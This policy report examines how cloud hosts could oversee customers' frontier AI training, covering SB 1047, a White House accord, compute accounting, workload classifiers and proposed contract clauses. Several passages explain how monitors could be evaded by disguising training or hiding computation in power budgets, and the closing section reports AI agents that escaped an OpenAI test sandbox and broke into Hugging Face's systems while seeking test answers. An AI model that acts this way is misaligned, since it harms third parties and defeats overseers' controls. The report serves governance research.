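The hypothetical customer with 16,000 chips for six months would probably have triggered these duties if its chips were part of a larger cluster, because the top-speed threshold of 10^20 applied to the operator's cluster. The customer only had to use enough of that cluster to train a covered model. The bill was wider than Biden's provisional test in this respect, and it also applied to customers of any nationality.

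The second step would have been the most useful addition to today's contracts. Under Azure's published terms for reserving chips, customers do not have to say what the computing is for. SB 1047 would have required Microsoft to ask whenever a reservation was large enough. Microsoft could have done so with a questionnaire and a look at the customer's business, without reading any code.

The section required operators to be able to stop a customer's machines but did not specify when they had to do so. It also did not require them to examine a checkpoint or confirm that the developer had tested one. The bill gave those safety duties to the developer, which had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut down its own model. A cloud company could therefore have met all its duties under the bill without knowing what the model could do.

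A shutdown could also have affected more than training. The section covered resources for running models as well as training them, so a host that cut off a customer's whole account to stop one training run might have interrupted a finished model that hospitals or banks were using. An operator would presumably have wanted an order from a court or the Attorney General before doing that to one of its largest customers.

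In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and size, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He did not single out the section on clusters, but his first objection would also apply to the duties on hosts, because a rule that begins at 10^26 FLOP misses a customer who trains a small model specifically on dangerous biology.

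After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. In its analysis, the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 still addresses computing clusters in one way, by setting up a process for developing a public one, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The one-page accord is voluntary. Each company promises to have internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

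The accord applies during training as well as deployment, so its wording is stronger than that of the Seoul commitments, which call for assessment during training only "as appropriate". But its wording about whose models it covers is just as limited. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as making each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely" and describes controls to monitor "its models". The published passages do not mention cloud services, rented chips or customers' training.

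Google signed the accord, along with Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026). Neither company appears to have joined later. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord, and the companies present were the same six, with SpaceX now representing xAI (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

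The accord therefore covers two of the largest developers on the big three's clouds, but only one of the three hosts. Anthropic has promised to monitor a new Claude model's abilities during training, including when it trains on AWS, and to have an outsider check the controls. Amazon has made no promises under the accord, even about its own Nova models.

At the December meeting the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees are to aim for a first compliance review by that January date. An auditor might well ask how a developer protects checkpoints on rented machines, and the developer would have to get some of the answers from its cloud company. Those answers would concern the cloud company's security and would not give it any role in judging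 the model.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly and set common standards. In theory, these standards could cover renting out chips, which Google, Nvidia and xAI do. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. If competing hosts agreed to refuse chips to certain developers, they would probably face even closer antitrust scrutiny unless a law required them to refuse.

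## What a cloud company can learn about a customer's training run

A cloud company will almost certainly notice when a customer is training a frontier model, because the customer rents tens of thousands of chips, keeps them busy for weeks and pays an enormous bill. The company will find it much harder to learn what the model will be able to do, because its own records don't show this.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what cloud companies know about their customers' computing, using privacy policies and interviews with providers. It found that the companies already collect much of the less intrusive information, but do not normally look at customers' code or data. The kinds of information below are ordered from least to most intrusive.

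| Information | What it shows about danger | Access the host needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing | Whether the customer's business fits the size of its order | Its own sales records |
| Chip count, duration and network layout | The largest run the customer could have done | Its own allocation records |
| Power and traffic patterns | Whether the chips are probably training a model | Its own meters and network equipment; for some readings, software on the rented machines |
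| Software and data | What the developer is trying to teach the model | The customer's files, which hosts promise not to read |
| Checkpoints and test results | What the model can do | The customer's cooperation |

### Identity and billing

Cloud companies know their customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and when they log in. Customers can fake much of this, but so few order enough chips for a frontier run that a cloud company can investigate each one, as banks do with high-risk clients. Heim and colleagues mention commissioning intelligence reports on who really owns a customer.

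Knowing who a customer is helps mainly when the order doesn't fit the customer's business. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest comparing what customers say they will use the chips for with public records of their business. A biology laboratory that used an unusual amount of computing power would stand out. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a front company can have a plausible business. The method doesn't help with Anthropic or OpenAI, whose business is training frontier models.

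Billing records also show which chips the customer had and for how long. Customers can hardly falsify these records, because the cloud company assigns the chips itself.

### Counting the FLOP in a run

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for a host's estimate of how much computation a customer has used. The host can use the hardware method described earlier if it knows or guesses the utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 29 days.

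The cloud company knows the customer used 69 million chip-hours because it bills for them, but it may not know that the chips ran at 40% of full speed. If it assumes they ran at full speed throughout, it gets 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an upper bound on all the computation the customer did on those chips, and therefore on any single training run. The customer may have trained several smaller models, or used some of the chips to serve a finished one.

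A cloud company can use an upper bound to rule customers out. If a customer's bound is 10^24 FLOP, the customer has not done a 10^26 FLOP run on that cloud. But if the company acted as soon as a bound reached 10^26, it would act too early. The 100,000 chips reach that bound in less than 12 days, when a developer using 40% of their capacity has done only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could get a better estimate by measuring how busy the chips are, or it could ask the customer.

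The host also has to choose the right peak speed, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's A100, an older chip, as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. If the chips in the example also doubled their speed on 8-bit numbers, and the host didn't know which precision the customer used, the safe upper bound would be 5 × 10^26 operations.

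### Runs spread over several clouds

Anthropic and OpenAI both rent from several clouds, so no single host sees everything they do. If the developer in the example splits its run equally among three clouds, each host bills about 23 million chip-hours and calculates an upper bound of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below a trigger of 10^26 even though the whole run reaches it. If the hosts used the 8-bit peak instead, each would calculate about 1.7 × 10^26 and notice the run, so whether the trigger works can depend on which peak speed the hosts assume.

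If the three clouds train the model at the same time, their chips have to exchange corrections to the parameters, normally after every batch of text. This sends a lot of data between the clouds, and hosts meter the traffic in and out of their clusters. Because joint training depends on this exchange, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limiting the connections between small groups of chips, so that the groups can't share corrections fast enough to train one model together. But researchers have developed methods that exchange corrections much less often, so light traffic doesn't prove that the clouds are working separately.

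A developer that uses the three clouds one after another only has to move a checkpoint between them. The parameters alone of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is very little for a data centre. But each host would see 100,000 chips running for about ten days. Partly for this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend that hosts estimate the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total. If a customer rents enough chips for a frontier run and leaves a third of the way through, it has probably gone elsewhere to finish.

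The hosts could also pool their figures. Avellar and Grunewald think limits on customers' computing would probably require cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The three hosts' combined total would then be 2.5 × 10^26, provided they realised they had the same customer. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic about detecting runs that developers split up to avoid regulation. But Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that this only works if each host can tell what its own chips are doing.

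### Recognising training from the outside

Workload classification means inferring from outside signals whether rented chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. The simplest version uses only the customer's order. A customer that wants tens of thousands of AI chips with a very fast network between them will probably train a large model.

Measurements can make the guess more precise. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to keep its chips at a fairly constant load, with regular communication between chips and little internet traffic. A model that serves the public usually has busier and quieter hours and constantly sends answers to its users. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

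Chips also behave differently during training than when a model answers questions. Answering a question requires only the prediction step. Training adds a correction step, which takes more computation than prediction, and then an update of the parameters. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster. They doubted that such results would hold in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

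Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider range of hardware and software. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use, and took them once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip:

- 867 runs trained a model, and the researchers had deliberately disguised nearly half of these as something else.
- 352 runs used a finished model, for example to write text or recognise images.
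- 185 runs did other work, such as mining cryptocurrency or rendering video.

The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. On ordinary workloads it had not seen before, it was right 97.6% of the time. On chip models missing from the data used to build it, it was right more than 99% of the time for undisguised work.

These results come from machines with at most eight chips, and a frontier cluster may behave differently. The classifier also labeled about 3% of non-training work as training. If a host checked 1,000 customers who were only running finished models, it might wrongly suspect about 30 of them. It could avoid most of these mistakes by checking only the few customers with enough chips for a frontier run.

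There is also some evidence from a real cloud. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues of the power that language models use in Microsoft's Azure data centres. Patel and colleagues were trying to plan electricity use, but they found systematic differences between training and running a model. Microsoft therefore probably has better data for telling the two apart than any outside researcher.

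A customer that rents whole machines may control the software that reports the chips' readings, and could then falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, with ten million measurements per second. The recordings covered 17 open-weight models, both in training and in use, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted these into training, use and other work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. It recognised training mainly by the step that updates the model's weights. Accuracy fell only slightly when they kept one measurement in 256, so a much simpler sensor might be enough. But they tested a single chip, and the largest model had 21 billion parameters.

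Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, also with one H200. Kimpson trained a monitor only on the declared work, in this case running a small language model and sitting idle, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

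One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A host would have to watch only a sample of the chips or wait until many of them raised an alarm together. The monitor also has to learn from a recording of the customer running only the declared work. If the customer trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal and fail to flag it later.

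Developers can also try to disguise their training, though this usually slows it down. Some disguises sometimes got past the classifiers from Rahman and Tajdari and from Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson's monitor caught nearly all the training hidden by five kinds of disguise, but none of these disguises was designed to fool that monitor.

### Training that looks like use

Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every recording of training contained at least one complete update of the parameters. In the later stages of frontier training, updates can be much further apart, because the model first writes many long answers and other software checks them. Writing the answers is the same kind of computation as serving users. If a developer uses separate chips for this step, those chips never perform an update, and a classifier would correctly label them as running a model, even though they are part of a training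 run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that it may become harder to tell training from use as the two converge. Traffic data should still help, because answers written for training mostly stay inside the cluster, while answers for users leave it. But answers also stay inside when a developer tests a model internally or has it write text for a future training run.

The distinction between training a model and running one may also matter less than it used to. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the focus has been on training because capability used to come from there. Models can now solve harder problems by using more computation on each answer, so a customer that only runs a finished model might still add to what the model can do.

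### Estimating computation from power

A host that doesn't know the utilisation of its chips might hope to calculate it from their power use. Kimpson and colleagues describe the relation as follows:

P = r × F + P₀

The power a machine draws is P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power for everything else, such as cooling. If r and P₀ were fixed, the host could calculate F from a power meter. But r depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it keeps the data, and the voltage. Whoever runs the machine can change all of these.

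An operator could therefore do the declared work with less energy than an inspector expects and use the difference for other work. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation someone could hide this way without raising the total energy suspiciously. They measured it as a share of what the machine could do in the same time using the declared number format. With A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16, which is above 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. That figure combines several worst-case assumptions that may not all hold at once, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41.

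At full speed, the example cluster could do 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the 0.41 figure applied to this cluster, a customer could hide about 10^26 FLOP, enough for another frontier run. The figure fell to 0.059 when the inspector had more powers, such as re-running the declared work under the same conditions. At that figure, a customer could still hide about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the example cluster.

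These figures apply to someone who is trying hard to deceive the inspector. Anthropic has no obvious reason to hide from Amazon that it trains models on AWS. If a developer tells its host what utilisation it gets, a power meter is a reasonable way to check that the number is plausible.

### Code and data behind encryption

A host that read its customer's files could see how many parameters the model has (N) and how many tokens of text the developer is using (D). It could then calculate the size of the run as 6 × N × D instead of guessing from chip-hours. The host could also learn something about the model's potential dangers from the choice of text. A developer that adds a large collection of virus genomes probably wants a model that is good at biology, though the host still wouldn't know how much the model had learned from them.

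Under the usual terms, as Heim and colleagues describe them, cloud companies access customer data only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law requires it.

Amazon has built much of this separation into its servers. Its Nitro system uses dedicated cards for networking and storage, and a small program called a hypervisor to keep virtual machines apart. Amazon says this design gives its staff no way to log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a customer's machine. Amazon can still see how many chips the customer has, how much power they use and how much data they send, because it needs this information to run the service.

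Cloud companies own the cables and switches between servers, and could in theory monitor the data passing through them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a scheme in which devices on these connections record random samples of the data going in and out of AI chips. A cloud company might be able to install such devices more easily than a foreign inspector could. But the samples could contain the customer's text or parts of its model, and would be useless if the customer had encrypted the traffic. Devices outside a server also miss any data that the chips inside it send to each other.

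With Nitro, the customer has to trust Amazon's design. Confidential computing shifts part of that trust to the processor's maker. The customer's program runs in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the host's own software cannot read. Data is encrypted on its way in and out with keys the host does not have. Nvidia's H100 and recent data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, according to Heim and colleagues. A developer that used it for training could store its code, data and checkpoints in a competitor's data centre with less fear that the competitor would read them.

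### Proving a fact without showing the weights

Confidential computing can also help a host learn something, because the processor can produce signed measurements. These are statements about what it has run, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Suppose Amazon wanted to know how an unfinished Claude scored on a test of dangerous biology, and Anthropic was willing to tell it that and nothing else. They could proceed like this:

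1. Amazon and Anthropic agree on a test program and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. Anthropic loads the program and a checkpoint into the protected area, where the program calculates a fingerprint of the checkpoint too.
3. The program puts the test questions to the model and calculates the score.
4. The processor signs a statement with the score and both fingerprints.
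5. Amazon checks the signature with a public key from the manufacturer, and compares the program's fingerprint with the one they agreed on.

Amazon would then know that this program had given this score to some checkpoint, without having seen the weights. It would not know whether the checkpoint came from the latest training run, because Anthropic could have loaded an older and weaker model. To rule that out, the training software would also have to run in protected areas, and the processors would have to sign the fingerprint of every checkpoint as the software saved it.

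Heim and colleagues expected that customers might be able to prove several facts in this way, including whether they had used a particular dataset. In 2024, however, nobody had fully validated the methods in commercial use, and researchers had done less work on proving facts about training than on testing finished models. One method for verifying training data required the developer to share sensitive information with the verifier.

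A developer can also prove what it did by having someone repeat part of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The developer might hand over two successive checkpoints and the text used between them, and the data centre would train the first checkpoint on that text to check that the result matches the second. This exposes the weights to whoever controls the data centre, so Anthropic would be very unlikely to accept one that Amazon alone controlled.

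*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes, meant for countries that do not trust each other, needs new verification hardware and a data centre that all parties have checked. A host and a customer with a contract could probably manage with less, at least if the customer cooperated.

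### Why the host needs a checkpoint

The size of a training run gives some indication of how dangerous the model could be. Heim and colleagues expect new abilities and their risks to appear first in models trained with a great deal of computation, so a cloud company that sees a run of 10^26 FLOP has good reason to ask the customer about it. But Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computing.

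Even among large runs, a cloud company cannot tell from size alone which are dangerous. Suppose two customers each train a model with 10^26 FLOP on the same kind of chips. One has removed detailed virology from its training text, and the other has added more of it. Their bills, power use and traffic could be almost identical, while only the second model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon. Someone has to question the models to find out.

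To run a customer's model, a cloud company needs a checkpoint and the customer's software. In practice, only the customer can supply the checkpoint. The company may well have the file in its own storage, but it cannot open the file if the customer has encrypted it and holds the keys.

The customer could help without handing over the weights. It could share the results of its own tests, which reveals the least, but the host would have to trust that the customer had tested thoroughly. It could also let the host's testers send the unfinished model their own questions and follow up on suspicious answers, though they might miss abilities that show only after some fine-tuning. Testers who have the weights can do that fine-tuning themselves, as Microsoft's may do with its own models, but the weights are what a developer would least like to give a competitor.

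## What it would take to extend the commitments to cloud customers

A year before it signed the Seoul commitments, Microsoft proposed that cloud companies help supervise frontier training. In Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), Brad Smith asked governments to license the development and deployment of the most capable models, and the data centres used for both. A developer would have to announce large training runs in advance, look for dangerous abilities and have outside experts test the model before release. A data-centre operator would have to meet standards for security and "safety architecture". Microsoft argued that regulators could not enforce the rules for developers in practice without regulating the data centres too. Microsoft was already such an operator, since OpenAI had developed GPT-4 on a machine with more than 10,000 AI chips that Microsoft had built for it in Iowa.

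Microsoft borrowed the phrase "know your customer" from banking but applied it mostly to finished models. Developers would have to "know the cloud", meaning use a licensed one, and in sensitive cases the cloud operator would have to know who was accessing a model. For training, Microsoft offered "one possible approach", in which operators would report computing use that looked like a large training run and a regulator would investigate. The developer and outside experts would still do the testing.

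In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that American cloud companies check every customer whose computing passed a threshold, initially set near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, and report those that matched the government's warning signs. The companies would ask these customers for the names of their directors and main owners, the purpose of the computing and details of anyone they sublet it to. The scheme would affect only a handful of customers, so it avoids the objection about cost that cloud companies later raised against the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal.

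Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme could also expand if the government made safe development practices mandatory. Hosts could then ask for confirmation that a customer followed those practices before giving it access.

A year later, Heim and colleagues gave hosts four roles: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by withholding computing power. They compare this with aviation, where governments make airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some. In most of their examples the government writes the rules, but they also suggest that a cloud company could put safety conditions into its own terms of service and enforce them itself. This suggestion is the most relevant to Microsoft, Amazon and Google because they could act on it without waiting for a law.

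### Five steps, and who would carry them out

An extension of the Seoul commitments could have five steps, each requiring more of the customer than the last. All five could use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's law and in the first version of Microsoft's framework. Microsoft considered a compute threshold the best available starting point but wanted to replace it later with one based on abilities. A threshold based on abilities would be awkward for a cloud provider, because someone would have to test the model to find out whether the rules applied to it.

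The work could be divided as follows.

| Step | Who does the work | Who decides | What the customer can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | The host's compliance staff | A compliance officer outside the sales team | Correct the record and ask for an internal review |
| Require a published safety framework | A small policy team with a public checklist | The same officer | Supply the missing parts within 60 days |
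| Require attestation | The staff of an independent evaluator | The evaluator | Ask for a second evaluator |
| Require checkpoint tests | The evaluator's specialists, with the developer's engineers | The evaluator, using thresholds fixed before the run | Have the test repeated within days |
| Reserve a right to pause | The developer's engineers, or the host's if the developer refuses | A panel that neither company controls, or a regulator | Get a hearing within days, and claim damages later |

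### Identifying customers and requiring a framework

The first clause would require a customer to state who owns it, what it plans to train, how large the run will be and when it will start. The customer would also have to report any major change to these plans. The host would need little more than company registers and its own sales records. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required much the same.

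The host should ask when the customer orders the chips. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the host assumes the chips run at full speed, the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would set off those warnings after about 6 and 9 days. Nobody could investigate a company's owners properly in that time. Customers usually have to negotiate such large orders with the sales team, so the host has an earlier opportunity to ask.

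The clause must also define which computing counts towards the trigger. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much computing as its final training run, because developers refine it repeatedly. If the host counted all of it, a developer could reach 10^26 FLOP with a final run of 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting all of it seems acceptable for a simple identity check, but the customer should have a chance to show that its largest run is below the trigger before the later, more expensive steps.

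Identity checks would most likely fail because customers split their orders among several hosts or shell companies. Similarly, when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers broke up their payments, and Congress eventually made this a crime. A cloud contract can forbid splitting orders, but the host still has to discover it.

The cloud company might also neglect the checks. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, and regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. A voluntary extension would need someone to check the cloud companies too, perhaps an outside auditor who publishes the results.

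The second clause would bar a customer from passing the trigger without a published safety framework that covers models in training and models for internal use. The host's staff would check that the framework states which dangers it covers, when the developer tests for them, what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and who decides. They should not grade the quality of these parts, because then Amazon, for example, would in effect be grading Anthropic's safety policy.

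Anthropic and OpenAI already have frameworks and would probably need to change little. The clause would matter more for a developer like the six Seoul signatories that had not published a framework by December 2025. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar condition that is even easier to check. The host would withhold the chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government of a large training run.

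A developer could satisfy the second clause with a vague document that commits it to very little. The hosts are in a poor position to demand more, because two of their own frameworks put only weak limits on training. Amazon could hardly make Anthropic promise to stop training after a bad test result without first making that promise itself.

### Attestation and checkpoint tests

The third clause would require an attestation before the training run starts and at regular intervals during it. An attestation is a signed statement by an outside evaluator that a company has done what it claims. The evaluator would read the developer's internal records, talk to its staff and check whether the developer was following its framework. The host would receive perhaps a page with the conclusion and any exceptions.

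The host could not do this itself, because the usual terms bar it from accessing the customer's code and data. An evaluator can get that access under a confidentiality agreement. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, so Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to use the same auditors for both purposes.

Attestation is weakest when the developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides what it may examine. The host could keep a list of acceptable evaluators and set a minimum scope for their evaluations. If the developer asks for a second opinion, the host should see both statements, so that the developer can't keep looking until it finds an evaluator who approves.

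Before the training run, the fourth clause would set which checkpoints the evaluator tests, which tests it uses, and what result counts as reaching a threshold. The evaluator would then tell the host only whether the model had reached the threshold. With confidential computing, the processor could sign the result, as described earlier.

If the evaluator tested the model after each quarter of the 29-day run, it would have only about a week between tests. That is probably long enough for automated questions about biology or hacking, but experts who try hard to bring out everything the model can do may need longer. The contract could therefore require quick tests at every stage and a deeper assessment when the scores jump, much as Microsoft does with its own models. The later stages of training also need tests, since they can change a model considerably.

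Using the thresholds in the developer's own framework would be simplest. Amazon would then not be writing safety rules for a rival, but a careless developer's models would get lax tests. A common minimum for all customers would be better for the public, but competing developers and hosts would have to agree on it, and their lawyers would worry about antitrust law.

Even with good thresholds, a test can miss an ability that appears only after fine-tuning or with better tools. There may also be too few specialists to test several frontier models at once. Rushed evaluators might then approve a model mainly because they found nothing in the time available.

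### The right to pause a run

The last clause would let the host pause a training run if the evaluator reports that the model has reached a threshold and the developer has not put the promised safeguards in place, or if the developer prevents the tests. The host would first tell the developer to save a checkpoint and stop, and would switch off the machines only if the developer refused.

Heim and colleagues think a host can easily cut off a customer's whole account, but cannot currently single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data. The contract could require the customer to keep its training cluster separate, so that the host could stop a training run without cutting off the customer's users. The host could also use milder measures, such as slowing the run, reducing the number of chips or fining the customer.

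At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, a pause that idled 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. If the host had to pay for every mistaken pause, it would probably never order one. If the developer always paid, the host could harm a competitor at no cost to itself. A reasonable compromise might be a first pause of three days at the developer's expense, after which the run would resume unless the panel extended the pause. The host would pay damages only if it had acted without the evaluator's report.

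Egan and Heim would let the government order a cloud company to stop supplying computing to a customer that breaks the rules of their scheme. A regulator would be better placed than a private panel to make this decision, because it would have legal authority and have to answer to the courts. Heim and colleagues also want a process for appeals and for correcting the problem, and would separate checks from enforcement so that a violation does not automatically lead to a shutdown.

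The host would probably be very reluctant to use the clause. Amazon, for instance, has invested in Anthropic and expects very large payments from it. Pausing also would not delete the dangerous checkpoint. The developer could copy it to another cloud and continue there unless every host had the same clause.

### Rivals, investors and trade secrets

Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it, so it has reasons to be too strict and reasons to be too lenient. Heim and colleagues worry about leniency. They warn that a host and a developer with close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from fast progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and eventually rules that keep hosts and developers sufficiently independent. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval,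 which suggests that their worry is justified.

The best remedy is probably to leave very little to the host's judgment. The host would check that a document exists, receive the evaluator's conclusion and carry out the panel's decision. This would also address much of the concern that three companies would gain power over their rivals. A host that could stop a competitor's training run at its own discretion would create a different danger, and competition authorities would be right to object.

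The hosts should also accept the same five steps for their own models. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by classifying its computing as internal use. If Google had to submit Gemini's checkpoints to the same evaluators as Claude's, it would have good reason to keep the tests fair and the pauses short.

Trade secrets are harder to protect. A rival that learned only that a model had reached a threshold for cyberattacks would know how far along the developer is, possibly months before release, and the dates of the tests would reveal the developer's schedule. The host could limit this information to a small team that has no contact with its own model developers. The evaluator could also report only problems, so the host would learn nothing new from a normal run.

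Some information would still leak, but an occasional yes or no from an evaluator seems a small addition to the sensitive information that the hosts can already get through their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Liability, expertise and repeated reviews

A cloud host's lawyers may prefer that the host know nothing about its customers' models. Suppose an evaluator told Amazon that an unfinished model could help with biological weapons, Amazon let the training continue, and someone later used the model in an attack. The victims' lawyers would want that report as evidence that Amazon knew of the danger. If Amazon had never asked for a report, it could more plausibly claim that it had only rented out machines.

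The right to pause partly answers this objection, because it lets the host act on what it learns. The contract could also state that the evaluator, not the host, vouches for the model, but that term wouldn't bind victims who never signed the contract. Only a legislature could give hosts reliable protection, and it should protect only those that act on a warning. Without such a law, this objection may well matter more to the three companies than any other.

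Developers can fairly say they know their own models best. Anthropic's staff choose the data, watch every stage of training and can compare a new Claude with all the earlier ones. The five steps use this knowledge by having the developer write the framework and run most of the tests. But a company can know about a problem and still fail to act on it, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

If each of Anthropic's cloud providers reviewed the same model, they would duplicate work and more people would have access to unfinished weights. A single evaluator could serve all the providers if they each accepted the same statement from it. Anthropic could authorise the evaluator to send that statement to every provider, so the providers would not have to exchange anything among themselves.

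The cloud companies would still need to share information to catch a customer that hides part of its computing. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, and they recommend official guidance. US authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, which is an encouraging precedent. Egan and Heim also mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Two cloud companies could use it to find any customer that is above half the trigger on each of their clouds.

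### Customers who leave

A developer that dislikes these conditions could move to another host. This would be difficult in the short run, because large clusters are scarce and Anthropic has promised minimum payments well into the 2030s. But a host normally can't add a pause clause to a signed contract without the customer's consent, so the three companies would have leverage mainly when a customer wanted more chips or better terms.

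If Amazon acted alone, Microsoft and Google could offer the same capacity without the review. If the three acted together, they would face the antitrust problem, and smaller clouds such as Lambda and Nscale could win customers by reviewing them less strictly. Heim and colleagues likewise expect risky projects to move to the countries with the lightest oversight. They propose international standards, modelled on those against money laundering, and consider limiting access to the newest chips to countries that adopt them. They concede that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only as long as the United States and its partners lead in chips.

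Cloud rental contracts don't cover a developer's own data centres. The 2023 and 2024 proposals all address this by law. Microsoft would have let developers build their own data centres if they met the licensing standards, and the other two papers would count computing that a company supplies to itself. A voluntary extension can't impose such rules, and Anthropic plans to build its own data centres. This objection is the hardest to answer. Because new data centres take time to build, the clauses could still cover a large part of frontier training for some years, but a developer determined to avoid review would eventually succeed.

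### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators would remove several of the difficulties. They could follow a model from one cloud to another and into the developer's own data centre. The developer would have one review instead of several, and no competitor would need to see its secrets.

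Hosts could then use a much shorter contract. It would require a customer above the trigger to have embedded evaluators, tell the host if the evaluators left or lost access, and let them report a serious danger that the customer had failed to deal with. The host would not need its own experts in biology or hacking, but it would still control the chips and could withhold them if the customer ignored a warning from the evaluators.

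The evaluators' effectiveness would depend on what they may see and whom they may tell. If they see only models that are nearly ready for release, they will miss models that a developer uses only for its own research. If they need the developer's permission to speak, their warnings may never reach anyone outside the company. The contract could require access to training records and internal models, freedom to choose what to examine, and a named contact at a regulator or the host. It should also prevent the developer from dismissing an evaluator for an unwelcome report, perhaps by requiring the developer to pay the fees for the whole training run in advance.

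### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass their tests and were looking for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

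The trouble began in OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which the agents also damaged. The agents misused an application that a customer was running on Modal, a smaller cloud company, but Modal confirmed that they had not broken through its platform's isolation. OpenAI's technical report also refers to the company's "public cloud environment", so at least part of its infrastructure apparently ran on a rented cloud. The phrase does not identify the provider, and OpenAI uses several.

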